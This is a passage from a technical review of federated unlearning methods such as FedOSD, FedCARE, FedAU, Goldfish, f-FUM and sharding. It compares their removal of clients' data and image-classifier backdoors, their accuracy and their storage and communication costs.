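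The original models scored 86.9 / 95.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 65.8 / 75.4 on CIFAR-10. For the first three methods, a backdoor that had seemed mostly or completely gone worked again in 40% to 75% of cases. Ascent had apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing the weights that encoded it.

These results need not contradict those of Halimi and colleagues, who checked the backdoor after one round of recovery. Pan and colleagues ran recovery for much longer and started from a model trained for 2,000 rounds. They may also have pushed ascent further than Halimi and colleagues intended, since accuracy after removal was so low. Still, an operator would normally continue recovery until the model was usable, so the later measurement is more relevant.

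FedOSD is also more accurate than the retrained models, which scored 81.7% and 58.3%. This is a weak advantage, because retraining had only 200 rounds to match a model trained for 2,000.

#### Blocking the way back in FedOSD

To stop the model from reverting, each remaining client in FedOSD compares its gradient gᵢ with a = w − w₀, the difference between the current and original models. Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive product gᵢ · a means that the update would bring the model closer to w₀. In that case the client removes the offending part:

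gᵢ′ = gᵢ − (gᵢ · a / ‖a‖²) a

The client then scales the result back to the length of gᵢ. If a = (2, 0) and gᵢ = (3, 4), their dot product is 6, so the client removes the first component, which leaves (0, 4), and sends (0, 5). This moves the model perpendicular to a instead of back.

On CIFAR-10, leaving out this step raised the backdoor's success rate after recovery from 2.4% to 34.0% but hardly changed accuracy, which was 65.9% with the step and 65.5% without it.

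The rule can still prevent the model from reaching the right answer. If ascent had taken the running example to −3.5, the remaining clients would need to move the model up to 1. The original model, at 4, lies in the same direction, so FedOSD would remove their updates entirely. A model with more weights could move sideways but never closer to the original, so it could not reach a retrained model that is closer to the original than it is.

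This also conflicts with Pan and colleagues' proof that recovery converges to the remaining clients' best model when the losses are strongly convex. Such losses have only one minimum, and the rule can keep the model away from it. The proof assumes without justification that a term containing the difference between the original and altered gradients averages to zero. FedOSD's good results in neural networks probably depend on the many other minima in those networks' losses.

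#### Freezing most of the network in FedCARE

FedCARE restricts recovery more strongly. The remaining clients freeze the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from a picture, and train only the classifier head, which turns those features into labels. The server then filters the average head update Δh:

Δh_safe = Δh − max(0, Δh · r) r

Here r is a vector of length 1 pointing from the head after unlearning to the original head. If r = (1, 0) and the average update is (2, 1), the server applies only (0, 1). FedOSD's clients recompute the direction removed from updates as the model changes, whereas FedCARE's server keeps it fixed.

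Li, Chu and colleagues tested the two restrictions separately on CIFAR-10. The table shows the backdoor's success rate after recovery.

| Recovery | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8% |
| Server filter only | 29.6% |
| Frozen backbone only | 20.7% |
| Both | 0% |

The paper's text gives 36.6% for the filter alone, but the order of the results is the same. Freezing the backbone helped more than filtering, which suggests that much of the backdoor was in the features. Freezing also prevents recovery from repairing features damaged during ascent, so FedCARE depends on its protected ascent step leaving them largely intact.

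In a direct backdoor test, FedCARE and FedOSD both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%, with nearly the same accuracy (79.4% and 79.3%). FedCARE took 200 seconds, excluding the time to train its generator, and FedOSD took 479. The methods differed more in a test without a backdoor, where FedOSD's accuracy on the classes that the target client held was 73.3%, about five percentage points below retraining, while FedCARE almost matched retraining. FedOSD's lower accuracy is the excessive forgetting one would expect from a loss that pushes the probability of every correct label to zero. However, the test measures accuracy on whole classes rather than on the target client's own records, so FedCARE's close match does not show how much information about individual pictures the model still retains.

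## Methods that fit two families or none

Some methods combine parts from several families, so it is harder to tell which part removes the target client's influence. Others remove that influence in a way none of the four families covers.

### Borrowed parts

FedRecovery subtracts a weighted sum of stored updates and then adds noise. Jeong and colleagues discuss it under both historical information and perturbation, and their table lists the noise as the method's way of recovering performance. That entry is misleading because noise lowers accuracy.

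One way to classify such a method is to take away each part in turn and check whether the rest would still remove any of the client's influence. FedRecovery would still subtract an estimate of the client's contribution if it added no noise. If it skipped the subtraction, the noise would have to hide the client's whole influence, and Fraboni and colleagues found that this took too much noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FedRecovery therefore belongs with stored history.

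FedRecover belongs with the stored history methods because without stored updates it has nothing to correct. Without its curvature estimates, it becomes plain replay, which works badly but still leaves out the target's updates. EWC-SGA belongs with reverse training because removing its Fisher penalty leaves ordinary gradient ascent. Both methods use curvature, but neither is a loss approximation method because neither uses it to calculate where the remaining clients' minimum lies.

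Subtracting stored updates also resembles gradient ascent, since both move the model against the target's training. *Unlearning during Learning* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists Wu and colleagues' subtraction method under gradient ascent. But subtraction reuses old steps, while ascent computes new ones and needs the target's data to do so. In the running example, client three's last stored update is 3.25, computed when the model was at 3.5. With a step size of 0.5, a new ascent step from the final model, 3.75, has length 3.125. In a neural network, the two steps can also point in different directions.

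### FedAU: a second last layer trained on wrong labels

Gu and colleagues' own method, FedAU, is harder to place. It divides a classifier into a feature extractor and a last layer, which turns the features into one score per class. To remove particular records, it works as follows:

1. The clients train the whole model as usual, including on the records to be forgotten.
2. The client holding those records gives each one a random wrong label and leaves its other labels correct. It trains a second last layer, Wₐ, on this mixture without changing the feature extractor.
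3. When the request arrives, the server replaces the original last layer W with αW + (1 − α)Wₐ, where α is small.

The last layer is linear, so mixing the weights mixes the scores in the same proportions. Suppose W gives a forgotten record the scores (6, 2, 0) and Wₐ gives it (0, 5, 1). With α = 0.1, the mixture gives (0.6, 4.7, 0.9), so the model picks the second class instead of the first. On other records, both layers should give the correct class the highest score, so the mixture should too.

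For class removal, the second layer learns to predict the unwanted class for every input, and the server uses W − βWₐ with a large β, which lowers the unwanted class's score. The other classes keep their order only if Wₐ gives them similar scores, which its training doesn't guarantee. The order seems to have been kept in practice, since accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes was 87.7%, about the same as with retraining.

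When Gu and colleagues removed backdoored records from a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy on those records was 0.35%, compared with 1.90% after retraining. Accuracy on the remaining data was 86.2%, compared with 87.4% after retraining. Combining the layers took about a millisecond, and training the second layer added about two seconds. But the client has to train that layer before the removal request, so it must know in advance which records it will want removed.

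FedAU did much worse when Wei and colleagues used it to remove a whole client with ordinary data. On non-IID CIFAR-100, the model still recognised 52.5% of the client's most memorised records, compared with 21.7% after retraining, and its test accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 63.9%. The unchanged feature extractor probably explains part of this. A last layer can easily treat pictures with a backdoor mark differently, but separating one client's ordinary pictures from everyone else's is harder. A departing client also has no correctly labelled data to keep, so Gu and colleagues have to draw on the original last layer while training the second one.

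Wei and colleagues count FedAU as weight manipulation because its random labels perturb the learned features. FedAU actually changes only the last layer, not the features. The classification still seems right, because the server removes the data's influence by combining two sets of weights according to a fixed rule, much as MoDe blends two models. FedAU could also be called reverse training, since learning wrong labels raises the loss on the correct ones, but that training takes place in a separate layer, and the data's influence stays in the model in use until the server mixes in that layer.

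### Distillation as a way of forgetting

Wu and colleagues used distillation to repair a model after subtraction. It can also do the removal, if the student learns from the old model only on data that should stay. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, start a new student model from fresh weights and use the old global model as its teacher. The clients then train the student to minimise

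L = Lᵣ − L_f + μ_c L_c + μ_d L_d

Lᵣ and L_f are the ordinary losses on the remaining and forgotten data, and L_d measures how much the student's outputs differ from the teacher's on the remaining data. The "confusion loss" L_c measures how uneven the student's predicted probabilities are on the forgotten data. With ten classes, it is 0.3 if the student assigns all the probability to one class and zero if it assigns equal probability to all ten. In the experiments, μ_c was 0.25 and μ_d was 1.

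The minus sign before L_f means that training performs gradient ascent on that term. Goldfish also lets each client split its data into shards, so it combines retraining, distillation, gradient ascent and sharding.

Wang and colleagues tested the terms separately on CIFAR-10. Training without distillation removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy, while training without the confusion loss left both accuracy and the backdoor's success rate high. The second result is surprising because the student starts from fresh weights and never trains to fit the forgotten records. The teacher may have passed on some of the backdoor through its predictions on other data, although Wu and colleagues' experiments had suggested this would not happen.

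The complete method removed the backdoor about as well as retraining. When 10% of the data was deleted from a CIFAR-100 model, the student reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the retrained model. The student probably learned faster because it had a teacher, but the gap also means that its behaviour was not especially close to the retrained model's.

Distillation used for removal does not fit naturally into any of the four families. Wei and colleagues mention distillation under stored history, which suits Wu and colleagues' method because it uses stored updates for the removal. Goldfish is better described as retraining with a teacher, since it needs no stored updates and most of its forgetting should come from the fresh start.

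### Forgetting and retaining in one objective

Multi-task methods train a model to forget and retain information at the same time. Jeong and colleagues describe FedHarmony, which learns from medical images while removing information about which site's scanner produced them. In FedME2, each client uses a small evaluation model to detect whether the main model still retains information about the data, and adds the result to the training loss.

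A newer method, f-FUM, separates the two tasks into alternating phases. Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, keep the old global model fixed as a teacher and train a student that starts as a copy of it:

1. Clients with data to forget train the student to move its predictions on that data away from the teacher's. The server averages their updates.
2. Clients with data to keep train the student to stay close to the teacher on that data and to predict the correct labels. The server averages again.
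3. After T repetitions of both phases, the clients run a few more rounds of step 2 alone.

The method is called min–max because it maximises a distance on the forgotten data and minimises a loss on the rest. The distance is an f-divergence, a general way to compare two probability distributions P and Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σᵢ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The function f is convex, with f(1) = 0, and different choices of f give different distances. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for two classes are (0.9, 0.1) and the student's are (0.1, 0.9). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.76, the chi-squared divergence is 7.11 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, while the other two can become very large if the teacher is confident. A distance with a low maximum should limit how strongly the forgetting phase changes the model. Karimian and colleagues found that the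 choice of f affected the balance between forgetting and accuracy, but not always for the better.

A small two-dimensional problem, in which mislabelled points lie near the boundary between two classes, shows why alternation is needed. Maximisation alone removed the effect of those points but moved the whole boundary, so the model misclassified clean points and recovery amounted to retraining. Alternating the phases distorted the boundary only near the mislabelled points. In the main experiments, f-FUM needed up to eight times fewer exchanges with the server than full retraining.

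In the running example, the teacher keeps the model from reaching 1, the value that best fits the remaining clients. With squared distance as the divergence, equal weights for the two terms in step 2 and a step size of 0.5, the first forgetting phase leaves the model at 3.75, because the student and teacher are still identical and the distance has no slope. The retention phase then moves the model to 2.375, the next forgetting phase to about 1.69, and the next retention phase back to 2.375. Further retention rounds leave it there, because the teacher pulls towards 3.75 as strongly as the remaining clients pull towards 1. The example is extreme, since this model gives the same output for every input. In a classifier, the teacher's predictions on retained data will mostly agree with the correct labels, so the two terms should conflict less.

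f-FUM is close to reverse training in what it needs and how it removes influence, although Karimian and colleagues distinguish it from gradient reversal. It needs the target data, and its forgetting steps push the model away from the old model's predictions on that data. The main difference is that ordinary gradient ascent pushes the model away from the given labels instead. f-FUM could therefore correct some of the old model's mistakes on the target data.

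In their survey, Liu and colleagues rule out multi-task methods for removing a whole client, because these methods need the target client to have both data to forget and data to keep. f-FUM avoids this requirement by having the target client handle forgetting and the remaining clients handle retention, but it still can't remove a client that has already left.

### Sharding and clustering

Another approach prevents a client's influence from spreading by training a separate model on each shard of the data. SISA, the best-known sharding method, comes from centralised unlearning and combines the models' predictions, as *BadFU* (2025) describes.

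If clients one, two and three in the running example each trained alone, their models would settle at 0, 2 and 10, with an average prediction of 4. Dropping client three's model changes the average to 1, which is exactly right because the other two models never depended on client three.

HDUS works similarly, although Jeong and colleagues list it under distillation. It has no server. The clients build a shared set of unlabelled data and use it to distil their knowledge into separate "seed" models. To remove a client, the others combine only their own seed models. Leaving out the client's seed model removes its influence, while distillation lets clients use different kinds of network.

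*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that sharding is difficult to combine with ordinary federated learning because the server repeatedly averages everyone's updates into one model. KNOT therefore clusters clients with similar models and training times, and retrains only the cluster containing the target client. It aggregates updates asynchronously, so the server doesn't have to wait for every client.

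The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S equal shards and r requests, each equally likely to affect any shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ʳ)

With ten shards, one request requires retraining one shard, but ten requests handled together affect 6.5 shards on average. More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. In Goldfish's MNIST experiments, accuracy rose more slowly with more shards. With three shards, deleting 10% of the data affected all of them, so sharding gave no advantage. Wang and colleagues recommend six to nine shards.

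Goldfish averages the weights of a client's shard models into one client model, which the server then averages with the other clients' models. If every shard starts the next round from the resulting global model, a deleted record can influence all the shard models, so retraining only one of them is no longer exact unlearning.

Wei and colleagues place SISA under stored history because it returns part of the model to a state before it learned the target data. There is a good case for this, since the operator must keep the separate models, much as SIFU, which clearly belongs to stored history, keeps earlier models to return to. Jeong and colleagues treat clustering as a separate kind because the operator retrains the affected group without having to estimate anyone's influence on the others. The separate category seems better because readers would expect a stored-history method to need a log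 of client updates and leave some error, while properly isolated shards need no such log and leave no error.

### What a family label tells a reader

The four families are better treated as components than as exclusive classes, because a method can use several of them. Usually one family does most of the removal, and the method can be labelled by it. Methods can also straddle classes when they are sorted by whether the server or the clients do the unlearning. *FedUP* (2026) divides methods into server-side and client-side, and describes the server-side ones as working "without client involvement". It includes FedEraser among them, even though FedEraser needs the remaining clients to train.

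"Stored history" usually means that the server kept records it can link to individual clients and that the target client can leave immediately. The remaining clients may still have work to do, as in FedEraser, or none, as in subtraction followed by distillation on the server. "Reverse training" means that someone still has the target data or a synthetic copy of it, so an operator who wants to remove an attacker can usually rule out a reverse training method from the label alone.

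The labels "weight manipulation" and "loss approximation" are less informative than the other two, so a reader has to check each algorithm to find out who must take part and how much training remains. Weight manipulation includes NoT, which needs neither history nor target data to remove a client, and FedAU, which needs the target client to train an extra layer in advance. Loss approximation includes a single Newton step from the finished model and rapid retraining, which discards that model and starts again.

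## How the families compare when tested on the same task

An operator can't tell from a method's family how well it works, and published results are hard to compare because each paper removes different data from a different network. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing all four families together, running six existing methods and their own FedMemPrune on three datasets. Other comparisons partly overlap with this one, but their results don't always agree with it.

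### Grouping records by how strongly the model memorised them

Wei and colleagues judge a method by how the unlearned model behaves, because the distance between weights turned out to be a very poor measure of unlearning. They retrained several CIFAR-10 models, all without the same client. The Euclidean distance between the weights of two of them was 141.9, and one of the two was 141.8 from the original model. An unlearned model could therefore be as far from a retrained model as the original is and still have forgotten everything it should.

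Accuracy on the target client's data as a whole can mislead too. A method could slightly damage the model's knowledge of ordinary pictures, leave the memorised ones alone, and still end up with the right total. The measure that Wei and colleagues propose, grouped memorisation evaluation, is meant to catch this:

1. The tester retrains three models without the target client.
2. Each of the target client's records x gets a memorisation score:

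   score(x) = P(original model is right about x) − average of P(retrained model is right about x)

3. The tester sorts the records by score and splits them into five groups: the top 5%, the next three groups of 5%, and the remaining 80%.
4. In each group, the tester compares the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained models' accuracy. The smaller the difference, the better the unlearning.

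Suppose the original model is certain to get a record right. If the three retrained models get it right with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.9, and the original model almost certainly learned that record from the target client. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the score is 0.05, and the other clients' data was enough for a model to get the record right.

### The joint test

Ten clients trained each model, and one of them left. For the non-IID tests, Wei and colleagues drew each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. They set its parameter α to 0.5, where a smaller α makes the shares more uneven. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a smaller convolutional network for EMNIST.

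The table gives accuracy in per cent on non-IID CIFAR-100.

| Method | Family | Most memorised 5% | All forgotten data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 21.7 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| FedMemPrune | Weight manipulation | 27.3 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| FedRecovery | Stored history | 42.9 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Rapid retraining | Loss approximation | 43.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| NoT | Weight manipulation | 47.0 | 63.4 | 57.1 |
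| Halimi and colleagues | Reverse training | 50.9 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| FedAU | Weight manipulation | 52.5 | 56.8 | 46.7 |
| FedOSD | Reverse training | 56.1 | 61.5 | 59.6 |

Five of the six existing methods come within three points of retraining on the forgotten data as a whole. FedOSD scores 61.5% against 61.3% for retraining, but it still recognises 56.1% of the most memorised records, more than any other method and over twice as many as the retrained model. These records make up only a twentieth of the forgotten data, so the 34-point excess adds less than two points to the overall score. FedOSD offsets this by scoring three points below retraining on the least memorised 80%.

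The pattern was the same when the clients held similar data. The retrained model correctly classified 23.2% of the most memorised CIFAR-100 records, FedMemPrune 30.8%, and the other six methods between 47.5% and 60.7%. Accuracy on the most memorised 5% of records in three further settings was as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | EMNIST, IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 12.8 | 12.2 | 47.4 |
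| FedMemPrune | 20.3 | 24.0 | 53.1 |
| NoT | 36.4 | 30.2 | 48.5 |
| Rapid retraining | 53.3 | 73.7 | 62.2 |
| Halimi and colleagues | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| FedOSD | 66.8 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
| FedRecovery | 73.9 | 43.6 | 74.8 |
| FedAU | 77.9 | 77.1 | 69.6 |

A method's family poorly predicts its rank in these tables. The two methods closest to retraining in all three of these settings use weight manipulation, but so does FedAU, which came last or second to last in every setting of the test. Of the six existing methods, FedRecovery did best on non-IID CIFAR-100 and worst on IID EMNIST.

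On IID EMNIST, FedMemPrune was closer to the retrained model overall, with an average difference of 2.0 points across the five groups against 7.3 for NoT. NoT was closer in the top group, by 1.1 points against 5.7, but this looks more like general damage than precise forgetting. In the next group, NoT classified only 75.3% of the records correctly. The retrained model got 98.2% of them right, so the original model had hardly memorised them. EMNIST is also an easy dataset. A retrained model misclassifies fewer than 3% of the departing client's records, which leaves very little memorised information to test.

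FedRecovery's own evaluation left open how much accuracy its noise removes, and the test accuracy figures fill that gap. FedRecovery scored 1 point lower than an ordinary retrained model on IID EMNIST, 4 points lower on IID CIFAR-10 and 16 points lower on non-IID CIFAR-100.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether unlearning affects the remaining clients evenly. They measured how much each client's loss changed and summed how far each change was from the average. On non-IID CIFAR-100, the sum was 0.024 for retraining, 0.043 for FedMemPrune and 0.050 for NoT. It was 0.087 and 0.088 for the two reverse training methods and 0.111 for FedRecovery. These results fit the concern that gradient ascent hurts the clients whose data most resembles the target's, though the last three figures varied a lot between runs.

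The evidence on running time is thinner. FedMemPrune took about half as long as retraining, and on IID CIFAR-100 only about a quarter as long. For the others, Wei and colleagues reasoned from the algorithms instead of timing them:

- FedRecovery should be the fastest, because it works from stored updates.
- FedAU should need very little time, because it trains only a last layer.
- FedOSD and the method by Halimi and colleagues should take about as long as FedMemPrune, because all three end with recovery training.
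- Rapid retraining should take longer, because its optimisation is more complex.

The ranking does not include NoT. The two methods it ranks as fastest had the lowest test accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-100. Its low placement of rapid retraining is hard to reconcile with that method's own evaluation, in which it was seven to nine times as fast as ordinary retraining.

### Reasons for caution about the joint test

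Wei and colleagues designed both the measure and the method that scores best on it. The measure suits FedMemPrune because the method targets memorised records, and four of the measure's five groups cover the most memorised fifth of the data. They also chose FedMemPrune's reset share separately for each dataset. I would still not dismiss the result as circular, because the standard is the retrained model, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, and FedMemPrune also had the highest test accuracy of the seven methods on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

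A less obvious problem is that the same retrained models seem to be used both to sort the records into groups and to set the standard for each group. A record enters the top group because those particular models got it wrong, so their accuracy there will be lower than a newly retrained model's. The printed figures suggest this happened. In a CIFAR-10 run with α = 1, the retrained models averaged 15.1%, 16.2%, 26.1% and 26.7% on the four most memorised groups, and each standard deviation is 0.707 times its average. Three numbers produce that ratio if one is zero and the other two are equal, so one retrained model apparently got every record in these groups wrong, while the other two got roughly 23% to 40% right.

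Two tables give different standards for the same CIFAR-10 setting, with 12.2% and 15.9% for the top group and 20.7% and 31.0% for the next. If the true standard is higher than printed, every method's excess on the most memorised records is smaller than it looks. The methods should mostly keep the same order, because the same correction applies to all of them. On non-IID CIFAR-100, the standard for the top group would have to rise from 21.7% to over 35% before any existing method came closer to it than FedMemPrune.

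Rapid retraining, as its inventors designed it, restarts from fresh weights, so the new model should retain nothing from the old one. Yet in Wei and colleagues' test on non-IID CIFAR-10, the new model recognised 73.7% of the most memorised records and 84.9% of the client's data overall, compared with 80.4% overall after ordinary retraining. They describe the method only as using Fisher information to guide unlearning, and they may have started it from the trained model. If so, they tested a different algorithm, and their results are weak evidence about the loss approximation family.

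### NoT against stored history and gradient ascent

Khalil and colleagues compared NoT with a partly different set of methods: FedEraser, subtraction with distillation, the projected ascent of Halimi and colleagues, MoDe, and FCU. FCU trains the model to resemble one that never saw the forgotten data, while preserving the low-frequency components of the old global model. The comparison included no loss approximation method. Ten clients held IID data, and one of them left the federation.

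Each table cell has two numbers. The first is the average difference from retraining, in percentage points, across the three accuracy measures and membership inference. The second is the communication needed, as a percentage of what retraining needs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-100, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Caltech-101, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
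| Fine-tuning only | 1.01 / 70 | 1.35 / 96 | 4.72 / 48 | 10.81 / 99 | 17.76 / 93 |
| FedEraser | 1.58 / 99 | 2.56 / 100 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Subtraction and distillation | 4.09 / 99 | 8.21 / 100 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Projected ascent | 0.98 / 88 | 1.28 / 88 | 4.68 / 49 | 5.83 / 91 | 13.78 / 3 |
| MoDe | 0.90 / 81 | 1.07 / 87 | 1.83 / 48 | 5.16 / 92 | 1.60 / 98 |
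| FCU | 0.81 / 99 | 1.47 / 75 | 0.84 / 47 | 2.51 / 50 | 1.61 / 49 |
| NoT | 0.29 / 53 | 0.75 / 96 | 1.78 / 44 | 4.73 / 83 | 0.79 / 46 |

The shares of computation are nearly the same as those of communication. The main exception is FCU on the vision transformer, which needed 49% of the communication but 61% of the computation.

NoT has the smallest average difference in three of the five tests. FCU beats it on both ResNet-18 tests and also needs much less communication on CIFAR-100. The tests on the two small networks are weak because fine-tuning alone comes close to retraining.

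Projected ascent hardly improves on fine-tuning in three of the five tests. The vision transformer had not recovered after projected ascent, so the method's very low resource use there is not an advantage. The model's accuracy on the remaining clients' data was 73.3%, compared with 99.7% after retraining, and varied widely between runs.

Averaging four numbers can also hide a failure to forget. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, NoT's average is 4.73 despite a 12-point excess on the forgotten data, because the remaining and test data match closely. Wei and colleagues found the same weakness, at a coarser level, in overall accuracy.

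NoT and MoDe performed similarly when clients deleted only part of their data. After each client deleted a random tenth of its Caltech-101 images, the average difference was 0.96 for NoT, 1.01 for MoDe and 19.06 for fine-tuning alone. NoT needed 52% as much communication as retraining, and MoDe needed 59%.

In a backdoor test on the same dataset, 80% of the departing client's pictures carried a mark and a false label. Accuracy on that client's data was 15.7% after retraining, 15.6% after NoT, 15.5% after FCU, 30.8% after MoDe and 62.8% after projected ascent. The result for projected ascent is consistent with tests by Pan and colleagues, in which recovery training revived backdoors after projected ascent. Khalil and colleagues describe NoT's communication and computation in this test as minimal, but FCU used less of both.

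### Clients with different kinds of pictures

Both of these studies divide a single dataset among the clients. Even in their non-IID tests, only the proportions of the classes differ between clients, and one client's pictures of cats look much like another's. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that real organisations hold pictures of the same things from different sources. None of the 15 earlier methods they list had been tested under those conditions.

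They built three federations from different datasets with the same labels. In one, nine clients held handwritten or photographed digits from MNIST, SVHN or USPS. In the others, five clients held small CIFAR pictures and five held larger ImageNet photographs, with 9 or 65 classes in common. Client one then asked to remove its pictures of one class, class 0. Huang and colleagues tried three general approaches, not any of the named methods:

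- **Delete and retrain:** client one deletes the pictures and trains again, while the other clients keep their existing models.
- **Relabel:** client one gives the pictures random wrong labels and trains on them.
- **Zero neurons:** the server sets to zero the neurons that respond most strongly to class 0.

The table shows client one's accuracy on class 0, then the global model's overall accuracy, both in per cent.

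| Federation | Before | Delete and retrain | Relabel | Zero neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.0 / 94.1 | 97.9 / 95.7 | 96.5 / 95.6 | 0 / 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 94.3 / 90.9 | 82.8 / 88.5 | 83.7 / 88.6 | 7.9 / 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | 62.9 / 69.5 | 45.7 / 73.0 | 51.4 / 69.9 | 0 / 60.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the first two approaches forget too little and the third does too much damage. They support the criticism of the third convincingly, because zeroing neurons also removed class 0 for clients that had not asked for it. But they do not establish that the first two forget too little. The other clients still hold pictures of class 0, so a properly retrained model would still recognise most of client one's. An accuracy of 97.9% on handwritten zeros may therefore be exactly right, but the study lacks the fully retrained model needed to check. "Delete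 and retrain" cannot serve as that comparison, because the other clients keep what they learned jointly with client one.

The starting model was also uneven. The three clients with USPS digits recognised only 26% to 29% of their zeros before unlearning. This rose to about 90% after client one had relabelled its own zeros, so some of the changes evidently come from further training rather than forgetting.

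Their own method, FedCCCU, belongs with weight manipulation. Each client estimates how much every neuron contributes to class 0 by raising the neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the predicted probability. The server then computes a ratio for each neuron:

R = (highest score at any other client) / (score at the requesting client)

The method zeroes the neurons with the lowest ratios. A neuron that scores 6 at the requesting client and at most 3 elsewhere has a ratio of 0.5, so the method zeroes it before a neuron that scores 6 everywhere, which has a ratio of 1.

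On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, FedCCCU reduced client one's accuracy on class 0 to 16.6% and did less harm to other classes than plain zeroing. Client two's accuracy on class 4 stayed at 86.4%, while plain zeroing cut it to 59.1%. The method should also prevent unfairness to clients that did not ask to forget anything, but clients two and three, which made no such request, lost most of their accuracy on class 0, dropping from 100% to 27.8% and from 94.1% to 20.5%.

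There is no usable evidence that FedCCCU forgets when tested with 65 classes. The figures labelled as clients one to three match those given elsewhere for clients three to five, so the requesting client's result appears to be missing. Some accuracies also change in steps of a third or a half, which suggests two or three test pictures per class. The criticism of artificial data splits is sound, but the study doesn't show how FedEraser, NoT or FedOSD would perform on more realistic ones.

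### Where the results conflict

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from researchers writing and tuning their own versions of each other's methods. *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (2023) proposes a common framework, OpenFederatedUnlearning, with classic baselines and a range of performance measures. It treats privacy, accuracy and efficiency as goals that often conflict. Shared code would make it much easier to check, for example, whether rapid retraining started from fresh weights.

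Studies disagree about FedEraser's speed. Its inventors found it about four times as fast as retraining, but Khalil and colleagues found that it used 99–100% of retraining's communication and gave slightly lower accuracy. Fraboni and colleagues found it slower than retraining. The inventors ran a fixed schedule, whereas Fraboni and colleagues counted the rounds needed to reach a set accuracy, which is closer to the work an operator has to do.

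Khalil and colleagues attribute the high overhead to the target client having joined in the first round, which they say forces both FedEraser and subtraction with distillation to go back to the first checkpoint. This makes sense for FedEraser but not for subtraction, which starts from the final model and in its original form needs no client to take part. Their version of subtraction must have included something more, probably long recovery training.

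FedOSD seems to forget too much in one study and too little in another. In the FedCARE experiments, its accuracy on the target client's classes was about five points below that of retraining. But on non-IID CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that it recognised 89.2% of the target client's own records, compared with 80.4% after retraining. Both findings can be true, because a model may get worse at a class in general while still recognising particular pictures it memorised. Differences in the length of the unlearning and recovery phases could also explain the conflicting results.

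Results also differ on whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Wei and colleagues found that it did so quickly on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary forgotten data fell only slightly. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, backdoors still worked 76–100% of the time after the remaining clients continued training. The trigger, optimiser and length of training could all affect the result. A backdoor test is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes fine-tuning alone as a baseline.

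The evidence on non-IID data conflicts in a similar way. Romandini and colleagues found that a departed client's measurable influence vanished within a few rounds when clients held very different data. On strongly non-IID Caltech-101 data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1), Khalil and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone left accuracy on the forgotten data at 80.0%, compared with 43.8% after retraining. With the same parameter on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning left 92.8% of the most memorised records recognisable, compared with 48.4% after retraining. Fine-tuning worked fully only when the clients had no classes in common.

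The size of the federation probably explains much of this. Romandini and colleagues simulated hundreds of clients, so each had little influence on the model to begin with. The other two studies had only ten clients, each supplying about a tenth of the training images. An operator with a few hospitals as clients should therefore not count on continued training to remove a hospital's influence, even if the hospitals' patients differ greatly.

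## What each family costs and what it needs

Unlearning methods use four kinds of resources: storage during training, computation when a request arrives, traffic between clients and server, and recovery training. An operator can work out much of this in advance from a method's algorithm. Running times also depend on the hardware, the network and the point at which each experiment stopped.

Suppose N clients train a model with M parameters for T rounds. At four bytes per parameter, a copy of the model or an update takes S = 4M bytes. In a round without the target client, N − 1 clients each download the model, train it and upload an update, which requires N − 1 client-rounds of computing and 2(N − 1)S bytes of traffic. The table gives the totals for removing one client.

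| Method | Family | Storage | Client-rounds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 0 | (N − 1)T | 2(N − 1)TS |
| FedEraser | Stored history | NTS/Δt | r(N − 1)T/Δt | 2(N − 1)TS/Δt |
| FedRecover | Stored history | (N + 1)TS | (N − 1)E | 2(N − 1)ES |
| Subtraction | Stored history | NS | 0 | 0 |
| NoT | Weight manipulation | 0 | (N − 1)R | 2(N − 1)RS |
| Newton step | Loss approximation | 0 | A + (N − 1)R | 2S + 2(N − 1)RS |
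| Rapid retraining | Loss approximation | 0 | (N − 1)R | 2(N − 1)RS |
| Gradient ascent | Reverse training | 0 | A + (N − 1)R | 2S + 2(N − 1)RS |

Δt is the interval between saved rounds, and r is the fraction of the usual local training that clients repeat in FedEraser. E is the number of rounds in which clients compute exact updates in FedRecover. A is the target client's own work, and R is the number of recovery rounds, which for rapid retraining means all its rounds.

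### Storage

With 20 clients, 100 rounds, every second round saved and 11.2 million parameters (about the size of ResNet-18), FedEraser's history takes

20 × 50 × 11.2 million × 4 bytes ≈ 45 GB

That fits on a laptop. A model with a billion parameters would need about 4 TB. But people often train only a small part of a large model's weights. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. The method's removal step changes only the adapter. If the adapter had 10 million weights, the history would shrink from 4 TB to 40 GB.

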